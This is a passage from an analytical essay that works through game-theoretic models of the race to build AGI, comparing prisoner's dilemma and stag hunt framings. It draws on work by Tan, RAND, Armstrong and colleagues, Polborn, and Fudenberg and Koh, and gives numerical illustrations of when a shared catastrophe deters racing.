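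Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x whatever its rival does, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival keeps to the baseline, the country must subtract c from this gain, because its acceleration alone would cause the cost. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the country does, so c cancels. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. If the gain is smaller, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

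They give no numerical cases, but we can construct one. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| It keeps to the baseline, the rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |

With c = 1, each country accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do, and both get 5 when they could have had 6. With c = 4, a country that trusts its rival to hold back stays at the baseline, because that gives it 6 and accelerating would give it 4.4. The bottom two rows differ by 2.4 in both columns.

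The cancellation when the rival accelerates depends on the RAND model's assumption that both countries bear the shared cost c if either has accelerated, even if the careful country wins the race. If a careful winner's system were safe instead, a country that kept to the baseline against an accelerating rival would avoid the cost one time in five. With c = 4, the advantage of accelerating would fall from 2.4 to 1.6, and with c above 12 it would disappear.

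*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a rival that might hold back. It assumes that a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses to maximize safety has none. A state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. The paper therefore gives two thresholds for how costly a catastrophe must be for a state to pause, one if its rival pauses and one if its rival races.

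The paper's formulas give both thresholds for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the system (σ = 0.1). Counting a safe win as 1, a state pauses if its rival does once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, it pauses even if the rival races, because it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning and making the outcome safe. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a state that sprints is then less sure of winning.

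Between the thresholds, the game is again a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of trust. Below both thresholds the states race, and above both they pause without needing to trust anyone. Tan's model has no counterpart to the case above both thresholds, because his follower can't affect what happens. If the careful side still has even a modest chance of winning when it holds back, racing stops being an equilibrium once the catastrophe is large enough.

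### Several rounds instead of one

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI has some chance of arriving and ending the game. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect what their existing AI earns and play another round. Suppose that chance is one in ten and c = 1, the case where a single choice gave a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The country that accelerates first gets a one-round head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. The chance of that is one in ten, so the head start is worth a tenth of 2.4, or 0.24. But accelerating also brings on the shared cost, c, of 1 whenever AGI arrives. If the pace doesn't affect ordinary earnings, neither country gains by accelerating first, and c only has to exceed 0.24 to sustain restraint, compared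 with 2.4 before.

Ordinary earnings can also favour accelerating. Suppose c = 4, the more dangerous case, and the countries have to fix their pace at the start, so that neither can punish the other. On average, nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If accelerating earned a country just 0.18 more in each round, the total would wipe out the margin of 1.6 that had made the baseline worthwhile. Faster development that brings in more money before AGI arrives could thus restore the prisoner's dilemma even where the final danger is large. Since companies sell their models long before anyone reaches AGI, these earnings seem to merit more attention than they usually get alongside the final prize.

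Punishment works only if a country notices that its rival has sped up. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to have ways to check each other's commitments and to share a view of the risk.

### Does the fear of losing turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma?

The writer Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, has argued that the nuclear comparison fails because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. If safety advocates are right about AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that refrains from building AGI therefore has nothing to fire back with if its rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

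*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026 by a teacher of philosophy, replies to him with a game much like the one above. Winning brings W, losing to a rival's safe system costs the same amount W, and a catastrophe costs both sides D. If neither builds, nothing happens. A state facing a restrained rival will then hold back as long as the chance of catastrophe is above

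W / (W + D).

This equals 50 per cent only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. A 10 per cent chance is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

The post also treats the nuclear standoff as a stag hunt, assuming that a first strike would weaken the enemy's retaliation without preventing it. In its example, mutual peace is worth 0, striking a peaceful enemy −2, mutual attack −4 and being the only victim −5. With those payoffs, a nuclear power would hold back if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would too, which is close to the 38 per cent in the AI example.

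The formula for the boundary has no term for how bad it is to lose, so the post is right that Ash's worry can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The term is absent because a state can't lose to a rival who holds back. But the worry can greatly raise how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before waiting is the better choice. In the running example with D = 20, the required confidence is 38 per cent if C, the further loss from coming second to a safe system, is zero. It rises to 51 per cent if C is 2, and to 83 per cent if C is 20, which makes defeat as bad as the catastrophe. If C and D then grow together, the required confidence falls, but never below two-thirds.

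Ash is therefore wrong about the type of game but may still be right about how it will end. A government that regards subjugation as no better than extinction needs to be very sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, and making the catastrophe look worse will do little to change that.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises of those who support it. They say that people who want the United States to race assume that artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. These people also assume that states are rational and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to overpower every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also have to improve extremely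 fast to stay ahead of every rival, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. So the assumption that makes V large also makes D large and π small. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might go to war to stop the project, and that whoever controlled the system might take over the country that built it.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. The printed matrix gives these payoffs only if one reads the column player's number first. With these payoffs, a state needs to think its rival only about 11 per cent likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

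The same paper describes a much less hopeful case, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Making both outcomes ten times worse would not change the decision, because the choice would still be between a 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome.

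Katzke and Futerman think the way out is for one side to make a credible promise to hold back if the other does. This would work in a stag hunt, where neither side wants to break a promise that the other is keeping. Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends partly on why states want the technology. A state that wants it only because its rival might get it gains nothing by building it when the rival has stopped, so even a modest risk is enough to hold it back. A state that wants dominance for its own sake would still gain from building it, so the risk has to outweigh that gain.

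The two motives are easy to confuse. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable because of both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will do so. Reassurance can reduce that fear without changing the incentive.

### Is the rival's acceleration the default?

Tan accepts that the RAND model can produce stable cooperation, but argues that it describes countries before a race begins, when they can still choose whether to cooperate. His own players are already racing, and he treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred."

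He has a point, because the stag hunt has two equilibria, and a player already in the bad one does worse by leaving it without the other. In the running example with D = 20, a player who stops while its rival carries on lowers its payoff from −2.9 to −4. Abraham and colleagues agree with this much, since in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

But Tan's default is an assumption about beliefs and doesn't follow from his equations. His model concerns the decision to deploy, and a rival that is building fast has not yet made that decision. It may be hurrying to have the option, and still hesitate to switch on a system with a one-in-five chance of ruining it. Seeing large data centres go up shows that r is not 1, but falls far short of showing that it is 0.

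Tan relaxes the assumption when he discusses verification. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, he writes, the leader can ignore the pressure to preempt and ask again whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. D then counts again. Tan asks for proof that the rival *cannot* deploy, which would make r equal to 1, but the calculation above requires much less certainty. With D = 20, a player could act on a belief that the rival probably won't deploy, or even that there is a fair chance it won't.

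The older models of preemption provide a better argument for his default than the one he gives. The two-by-two game describes one moment, but safety research keeps raising π. With V = 4 and D = 20, the race is a stag hunt until π reaches 0.875. Deploying alone then becomes profitable, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma until π is about 0.93, when even mutual racing is better than nothing. If safety improves at a rate of λ = 0.5 per year, the prisoner's dilemma begins after a little over four years and lasts for about fourteen months.

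If both players look ahead to the fourth year, each knows that the other will want to deploy once π passes 0.875, which would leave the follower with −2.5. Deploying slightly sooner, at π = 0.87, reduces a player's payoff by only 0.12, so each plans to go a little early. Each can also foresee the other's plan, so the date moves earlier, towards the preemption threshold. Better safety starts this undercutting because it gives both players a date after which restraint will no longer hold.

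This argument also needs strong assumptions. Each player must be sure that the other will deploy as soon as deployment is in its interest, and neither can respond to the other's moves before then. Rivals who watched each other and matched each other's pace could interrupt the process, and it never starts if nobody expects the systems to become safe enough to be worth deploying. Still, the argument shows that a stag hunt today does not guarantee restraint if both sides expect a prisoner's dilemma later.

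### What would tell the two games apart?

Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the rivals are playing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. The choice of game should rest on evidence about what each side wants and expects.

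The fact that companies and countries are racing is poor evidence of which game they are in, because players who expect each other to race will do so in either one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in the racers' selfish interest, and admits that the point is hard to get across. To many people it sounds like denying that a race is happening when they can see it.

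The same difficulty affects an example that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* takes from critics of a moratorium. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be made safe. About a month earlier Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. But the United States had not paused, and both games predict that a Chinese company will race when its American competitors are racing.

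A better test would be what a rival does when it has good reason to believe the other side is holding back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the rival speeds up to win, and probably a stag hunt if it slows down too. Private assessments would also help, especially any in which a government had asked whether its rival would deploy a dangerous system even if nobody else was about to.

*Are we Doomed* argues that people increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. It cites the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is evidence about D but only weak evidence about r, because a government can be badly frightened of AI and still be convinced that its rival will not hold back.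 It is indirectly useful, since a player who rates D at 200 needs far less trust in its rival than one who rates it at 20.

That holds only if both sides are frightened. Suppose one government puts D at 200 and its rival puts it at 8. The rival expects to gain 0.6 by deploying alone, so it will deploy whatever it is told, and a worried government that knows this has no reason to wait. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by giving both countries the same view of the risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model. An American government deciding whether to hold back may therefore most need to know how dangerous the Chinese leadership thinks the technology is. The August 2026 post mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control, but its author is unsure how to interpret it, and a leader who acknowledges a risk in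 public may still think the prize is worth it.

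## What if the players are not equally likely to cause the catastrophe?

If the rival is certain to deploy unless the player deploys first, the mutual restraint of the stag hunt is impossible, and the player can only choose between leading and following. In Tan's model, D does not affect that choice, but only because both systems are equally likely to fail. Two real systems would probably differ in safety, and their builders might disagree about which was safer.

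Let π₁ be the probability that the player's own system is safe, and π₂ the probability that the rival's is. With S = 0, the payoffs are

L = π₁V − (1 − π₁)D − I

F = −(1 − π₂)D.

The leader runs the risk of its own system, and the follower runs the risk of its rival's. Subtracting one from the other gives

L − F = π₁V − I + (π₁ − π₂)D.

If the two systems are equally safe, the last term is zero and D has no effect. Otherwise, D can increase or decrease the advantage of leading. The table shows this advantage in the running example (V = 4, I = 1) for a player whose own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. The figures are again only illustrations.

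| Chance that the rival's system is safe | D = 0 | D = 20 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −17.8 |

### The saviour premium

The top row describes a player who thinks its own system is the safer one. The extra incentive to lead, (π₁ − π₂)D, is Tan's saviour premium. It is worth 2 when D is 20, and 20 when D is 200. The prize above which leading beats following becomes

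V = (I − (π₁ − π₂)D) / π₁,

which is −1.25 at D = 20. A negative threshold means that the player would deploy even for a worthless prize, simply to keep the rival's system from being switched on.

A bigger catastrophe now speeds up the race, whereas it made no difference in the basic model. Tan concludes that the people who worry most about the catastrophe, and trust their rivals least, have the strongest reason to hurry. He also expects a limited disaster to speed up the race, because it would persuade the players that D is larger than they thought. But a player whose own system caused the accident might also lower its estimate of π₁, which would shrink the premium or change its sign.

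### A safer rival, or a later one

Tan works out only the case in which the player thinks itself safer, but the same equation covers the opposite case. If the rival's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe, leading is still slightly better for the player at D = 20. Above D = 22, the player would rather let the rival win, even though the player would get none of the prize. Letting the rival win is better whenever the rival's safety advantage exceeds (π₁V − I)/D, which is 11 percentage points at D = 20 and only 1.1 points at D = 200. A player who expects a terrible catastrophe should therefore step aside for a rival that is even slightly safer.

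A rival may also be safer just because it will deploy later. In Tan's formula for safety research, π = 1 − e^(−λτ), a developer with λ = 0.5 per year takes about seventeen months to raise π from 0.8 to 0.9. If D is 200, a player whose π is 0.8 would rather follow than lead today if the rival will spend more than about six more weeks on safety. If D is 20, the rival would have to spend at least nineteen more months.

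This restraint may not last. A player who prefers not to deploy today can plan to deploy the day before its rival does. By then its system will be almost as safe as the rival's, so D will again make almost no difference. The prospect of a later, safer launch restrains a player permanently only if that player can't deploy just before its rival.

### When a second deployment adds its own risk

The saviour premium depends on the leader stopping the rival from deploying at all, which happens in Tan's game because the game ends with the first deployment. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does, and that the two systems fail independently, each with probability 0.2.

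If the player stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If it deploys as well, both systems are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 36 per cent. Assume that the player gets there first and collects the prize only if both systems prove safe. The advantage of deploying over staying out is then

π²V − I − π(1 − π)D.

This is −1.64 at D = 20 and −30.44 at D = 200, and is positive only if D is below 9.75. A large enough catastrophe can therefore deter a player even when that player cannot stop its rival, because staying out avoids the risk that its own system would add. Having a slightly safer system doesn't justify joining here, since that system would run alongside the dangerous one instead of replacing it.

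The result depends heavily on what the player would do if it lost the race. If it would deploy anyway, it faces the same 36 per cent risk whether it wins or loses, and D cancels as before. The failures also may not be independent. If two companies train their systems by the same methods, both systems may have the same flaw. If they always failed together, the second deployment would add no risk.

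### When the players fear different amounts

Tan gives both players the same loss from a catastrophe, D, and leaves unequal losses to future work. If both systems are equally likely to be safe, unequal losses don't change the choice between leading and following. Suppose each system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, but one government puts the loss at 20 and the other at 200. Each still gains 2.2 by leading, because its own expected loss is the same whether it leads or follows.

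D no longer cancels out if a player's loss depends on whose system failed. Suppose a government would lose 25 if its own system failed, perhaps because the damage would start at home, and 20 if its rival's system failed. Its advantage from leading then falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Legal liability for the leader would work in the same way.

Unequal fears also matter once a player thinks the systems differ in safety. If two governments each think their own system is ten points safer than their rival's, the one that puts D at 200 has a saviour premium ten times as large as the one that puts it at 20.

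### When each side chooses how careful to be

These examples treat the safety of each player's system as fixed, but in practice players can cut corners to go faster. The model that started this line of work comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so the losers' choices have no effect on the risk.

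A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues, who use this term, do not vary the size of the disaster separately, but a lower e can represent a worse disaster, because losing to a rival is then less bad by comparison. In the running example, without the cost I, e equals V / (V + D), which is 0.17 when D = 20 and 0.02 when D = 200.

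Two teams that know neither their own skill nor their rival's each choose a safety level of μ / 2e, up to a maximum of 1, where μ measures how widely skill varies. When μ is small, skill matters less to who wins and cutting corners matters more. With μ = 0.1 and D = 20, both teams choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. They become more careful as D grows, and take no risk once it reaches 76.

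D deters these teams because a team that lowers its own safety standards creates extra danger. It becomes more likely to win, but with a less safe system than its rival would have built. In Tan's model, safety depends only on how much time has passed, so neither player can choose to be less careful than the other.

More knowledge can make this race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each team knows both. A team that sees a rival just behind it risks losing if it is careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of knowledge depends on how much luck influences the result. If the side with the higher score always wins,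 open information can be riskier than private information. If luck gives the weaker side a real chance, open information is safer, and both sides cut fewer corners because doing so is less likely to decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, as it might if both states carried out dangerous tests. This second source of risk makes the states less careful. If each state's choice counts for half of overall safety and enmity is at its maximum, two states that don't know their capabilities choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's carelessness counted, provided that level was below the maximum. Caution slows a state as much as before but gives it only half as much protection. In the earlier example, a second system held the player back because the player could still stay out, whereas these states are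 both going to take part and can only decide how carefully.

### The most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology, and looser versions are more powerful. A version that is too loose triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Nobody knows where that threshold is, but it is the same for all players, so only the loosest version determines whether the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't, the players compete for a prize, which a player with a looser version is more likely to win.

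A player that is stricter than its loosest rival loses strength without becoming any safer. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where the players don't randomize, they therefore all choose the same level of restriction. If everyone else has dropped every restriction, the best reply is to do the same, however terrible the catastrophe, as in Tan's cancellation. But a player that becomes looser than all its rivals adds to the risk, and D counts in full against that extra step. Equilibria with more restraint can therefore exist too.

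Whether a restrained equilibrium holds depends only on the player that values the prize most relative to the catastrophe. The numerical example in Polborn's paper assumes that risk rises in a straight line with looseness and gives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium. The figures below come from applying that formula to two players with V = 4, leaving out I.

| How strongly the contest rewards looseness | D = 20 | D = 200 |
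|---|---|---|
| A player 10 per cent looser than its rival wins 57 per cent of the time | 12% | 1.5% |
| A player 10 per cent looser than its rival wins 95 per cent of the time | 58% | 13% |

A larger catastrophe makes the players more careful only if both of them fear it more. If one player puts the damage D at 200 and the other at 20, the risk is the same as if both put it at 20. The more fearful player matches its rival's restrictions because being stricter would not protect it. Polborn also shows that if looser restrictions give a decisive enough advantage, the only equilibrium is for every player to drop all restrictions.

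The two models disagree about whether adding players raises the risk of catastrophe. When teams don't know their skill, going from two teams to five raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice* from 50 to 80 per cent (with e = 1 and μ = 1). In Polborn's example, the same change lowers it from 12 to about 8 per cent at D = 20. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely in a crowded race, so each team risks less by being reckless. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers everyone, including itself, even if it loses, and a slightly looser system is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

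Polborn's result is not a good reason to take much comfort. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one of their results as showing that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

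### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* has players choose between racing and pausing, rather than choosing a level of safety on a sliding scale. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

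The loss from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to a safe victory worth 1 and can be greater than 1. *Racing to the Precipice* did not allow for a disaster worse than defeat at full enmity. In the running example, D = 20 and V = 4, so C = 5.

The earlier thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 were for two equal states, but the same formulas apply when one state is ahead. The table compares equal states with a race in which the leading state would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. As before, the winner takes everything and σ = 0.1.

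| Outcome, with the paper's name for it | Equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust (Trust) | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The leading state pauses and the other races (Subversion) | Does not occur | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

When C is 5, equal states need to trust each other to pause, but if one is far ahead, both pause without that trust. The leading state has enough of a lead to be careful, and once it has paused, the state behind does better to pause too. When C is 2 or 3, the state behind does not pause, and the leader's pause raises that state's chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. The leader still pauses because doing so reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 5 per cent.

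Other work is mixed on how a side that is behind would behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, which was faster and paid better, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent. That risk fell only on the participant who took it, so it could not cancel out as the risk of a shared catastrophe does. Bearing their own risk may therefore restrain people less than the equations suggest.

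A blog post about the moratorium paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens both its developer and the rival. Tan starts from the same fact but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because his follower cannot win with a safer system.

The KU Leuven model assumes that pausing removes the risk entirely, which is optimistic because nobody knows how to make such a system perfectly safe. If a pause slowed a state just as much but left a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds for equal states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. The argument still holds, but the catastrophe would have to be much worse before a state would pause alone.

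### When both sides think they are the safer one

Tan argues that the saviour premium is already visible in the AI industry. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that being at the frontier gives Anthropic leverage over the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's founding of xAI to counter systems he considered misaligned, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's argument that US-led AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

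Of these arguments, Musk's comes closest to claiming that π₁ is greater than π₂. Amodei's is a reason to be near the front, but not necessarily to deploy first. Altman's is about who would control a system that worked, so it belongs with the fear of defeat. All three men also had commercial reasons to favour building AI, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believed about safety. Still, each rival could easily come to believe that it was the careful one, because it knows its own precautions in detail and sees little of the other's.

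Two rivals can each act as if their own system were the safer one, though at most one can be right. Suppose each believes that its own safety research advances at λ = 0.5 per year and its rival's at three-quarters of that speed. When a player puts its own system's chance of safety at 80 per cent, it will put its rival's at about 70 per cent. Without this belief, competition could push the players to deploy after about seven months of research, with a 25 per cent chance of safety. With it, each would be willing to deploy earlier to get ahead of its rival, and the more it feared the catastrophe, the less time it would spend on safety research. With D = 20, it would be willing to deploy after about three months, when it put its own chance of safety at 11 per cent. With D = 200, it would be willing to do so after two weeks, when it put that chance below 2 per cent.

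Agreement about who is safer could reverse this. Suppose D is 200 and both sides agree that one system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and the other 0.8. The less safe player would rather follow, by 17.8, and would not want to deploy if nobody else did. The safer player can therefore wait as long as a developer without a rival would, until its system has about a 98.5 per cent chance of being safe.

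Reaching such an agreement would be hard. At D = 200, whether the less safe player should race or step aside depends on a difference of about one percentage point, and nobody can measure the safety of an AGI that precisely. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate its own safety record. A safer rival is also more likely to end up in charge, which matters to a government that fears defeat. If the less safe player lost a further 20 by coming second to a safe system, leading would again be better for it, by 0.2, even with D at 200.

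## Can rivals who watch each other slow down without an agreement?

Each player in Tan's model makes one irreversible decision, whereas AI companies make many smaller decisions while watching their rivals, such as when to train the next model or whether to pause for a few months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei had urged AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

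### A race with adjustable speeds

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A year at full speed adds 1 to a firm's capability. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. Safety is the highest capability that alignment research and institutions can currently cope with, and it advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

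No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below safety. Once the frontier is above safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. Its chance per year is the hazard, λ (in Tan's formula, λ was instead the speed of safety research). The hazard may be constant, or it may grow as the frontier moves further above safety.

Both firms earn profits until a disaster happens. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. If one firm races while the other stands still, the racer's profits grow by 30 per cent a year and the other's shrink by 10 per cent. If both race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and that the firms discount future profits at a rate δ of 30 per cent a year. These numbers,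 and the results computed from them below, are only illustrations.

### How dangerous must racing be?

Suppose the firms are level with each other and the frontier is exactly at safety. If both pace (develop at speed g), their profits grow by g(α − β), or 10 per cent a year, and there is no danger. If both race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year, but they face the hazard.

A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows steadily forever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, because each year it removes the same share of what the firm can still expect to earn. So the two courses are worth

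pacing: 1 / (δ − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (δ + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth both firms get by racing. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent a year, so the firms prefer to pace together once the hazard reaches that level. Pacing is worth five years of present profit to each firm, while racing is worth 6.7 years at a hazard of 5 per cent and 4.5 years at 12 per cent.

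Below 10 per cent, rivals can't sustain pacing indefinitely. A firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, because the worst the rival can do to it is keep level.

This is a high threshold, since a hazard of 10 per cent a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of disaster within five years. Firms facing a slightly lower hazard would still race, and by their own reckoning they would be right to, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the losses of others would pace more readily. The formula can be extended to include such losses. If each firm also counted a loss worth five years of its profits at the time of the disaster, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, and if that extra loss were worth 45 years of profits, it would fall to 1 per cent. In this race, then, a worse catastrophe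 does favour restraint.

### Why the loss does not cancel

Suppose each firm must choose between pacing and racing at the start and can never change its mind. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one firm, in years of its present profit.

| Outcome for one firm | λ = 5% | λ = 12% | λ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races, the rival paces | 10 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Both race | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
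| It paces, the rival races | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Tan's cancellation still appears in the bottom two rows, where the rival races regardless. Racing is better there at every level of hazard, because the rival sets the frontier and a firm that slows down faces just as much danger. In the top two rows, a firm that races creates the danger itself, so the full hazard counts against racing.

At 12 per cent, these payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, they make a stag hunt. (At 5 per cent there is no dilemma for the firms, since both do better by racing, though the public might disagree.)

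If the firms can change speed whenever they like, then at 12 per cent a firm that breaks away from a pacing rival gets 5.9 only if the rival never responds. If the rival starts racing at once, the firm gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 it had while both were pacing. So pacing can hold even in the prisoner's dilemma, if each firm sees what the other is doing. A firm also gives up less by slowing down than it does in Tan's model, because it can start again from where it stopped if its rival keeps racing. A firm with a lead can remove the danger entirely for a while by working on safety until its rival catches up.

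### Racing, pacing or either

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always develops at full speed. A firm using the pacing strategy adjusts its speed to its position. When the two firms are level, they race up to safety if they are below it, move at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are above it. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response. The leader may slow down immediately, advance a little further first, or, if safety is far behind, race forever.

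Even level firms will wait only a limited time for safety to catch up, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. In the example, two level firms would wait at most five and a half months if the hazard is 12 per cent, and about nineteen months if it is 20 per cent. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race. Pacing is therefore possible only if the frontier hasn't already moved too far ahead of safety.

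A pair of strategies is an equilibrium here only if each firm's choice is a best reply in every situation that could arise, including ones that the firms never expect to reach. With a constant hazard, this gives three regions:

| Hazard in the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing |

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the choice of a firm that is slightly ahead, at safety, with a rival behind it that never slows down. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Above 15 per cent, the leader does better by pacing, so "always race" is no longer a best reply in every situation. Above the same cutoff, a firm would not break away from a pacing rival even if it knew that the rival would never respond.

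Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical case in which a firm with a small lead tries pacing against a rival that always races, then goes back to racing when the rival draws level. Relative to its initial profit rate, the firm's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A profit-maximizer facing such a rival would reject the attempt, but the loss is only about 1.5 per cent. A firm that saw even a modest chance of its rival slowing down in response might well consider it worth trying.

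If the hazard grows with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from safety worth the same. If R is that worth, the effective hazard is

1/R − (δ − α + β).

If the hazard in the example starts at zero and rises by five percentage points for every year of joint racing, the effective hazard is 14.7 per cent, which is in the middle region. It would be higher for more patient firms, because they care more about the later years, when the hazard is greater.

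Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, because firms that pace then give up less growth. At g = 0.9 the two cutoffs fall to 2 and 3 per cent, and at g = 0.1 they rise to 18 and 27 per cent. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Threats, turns and the risk that remains

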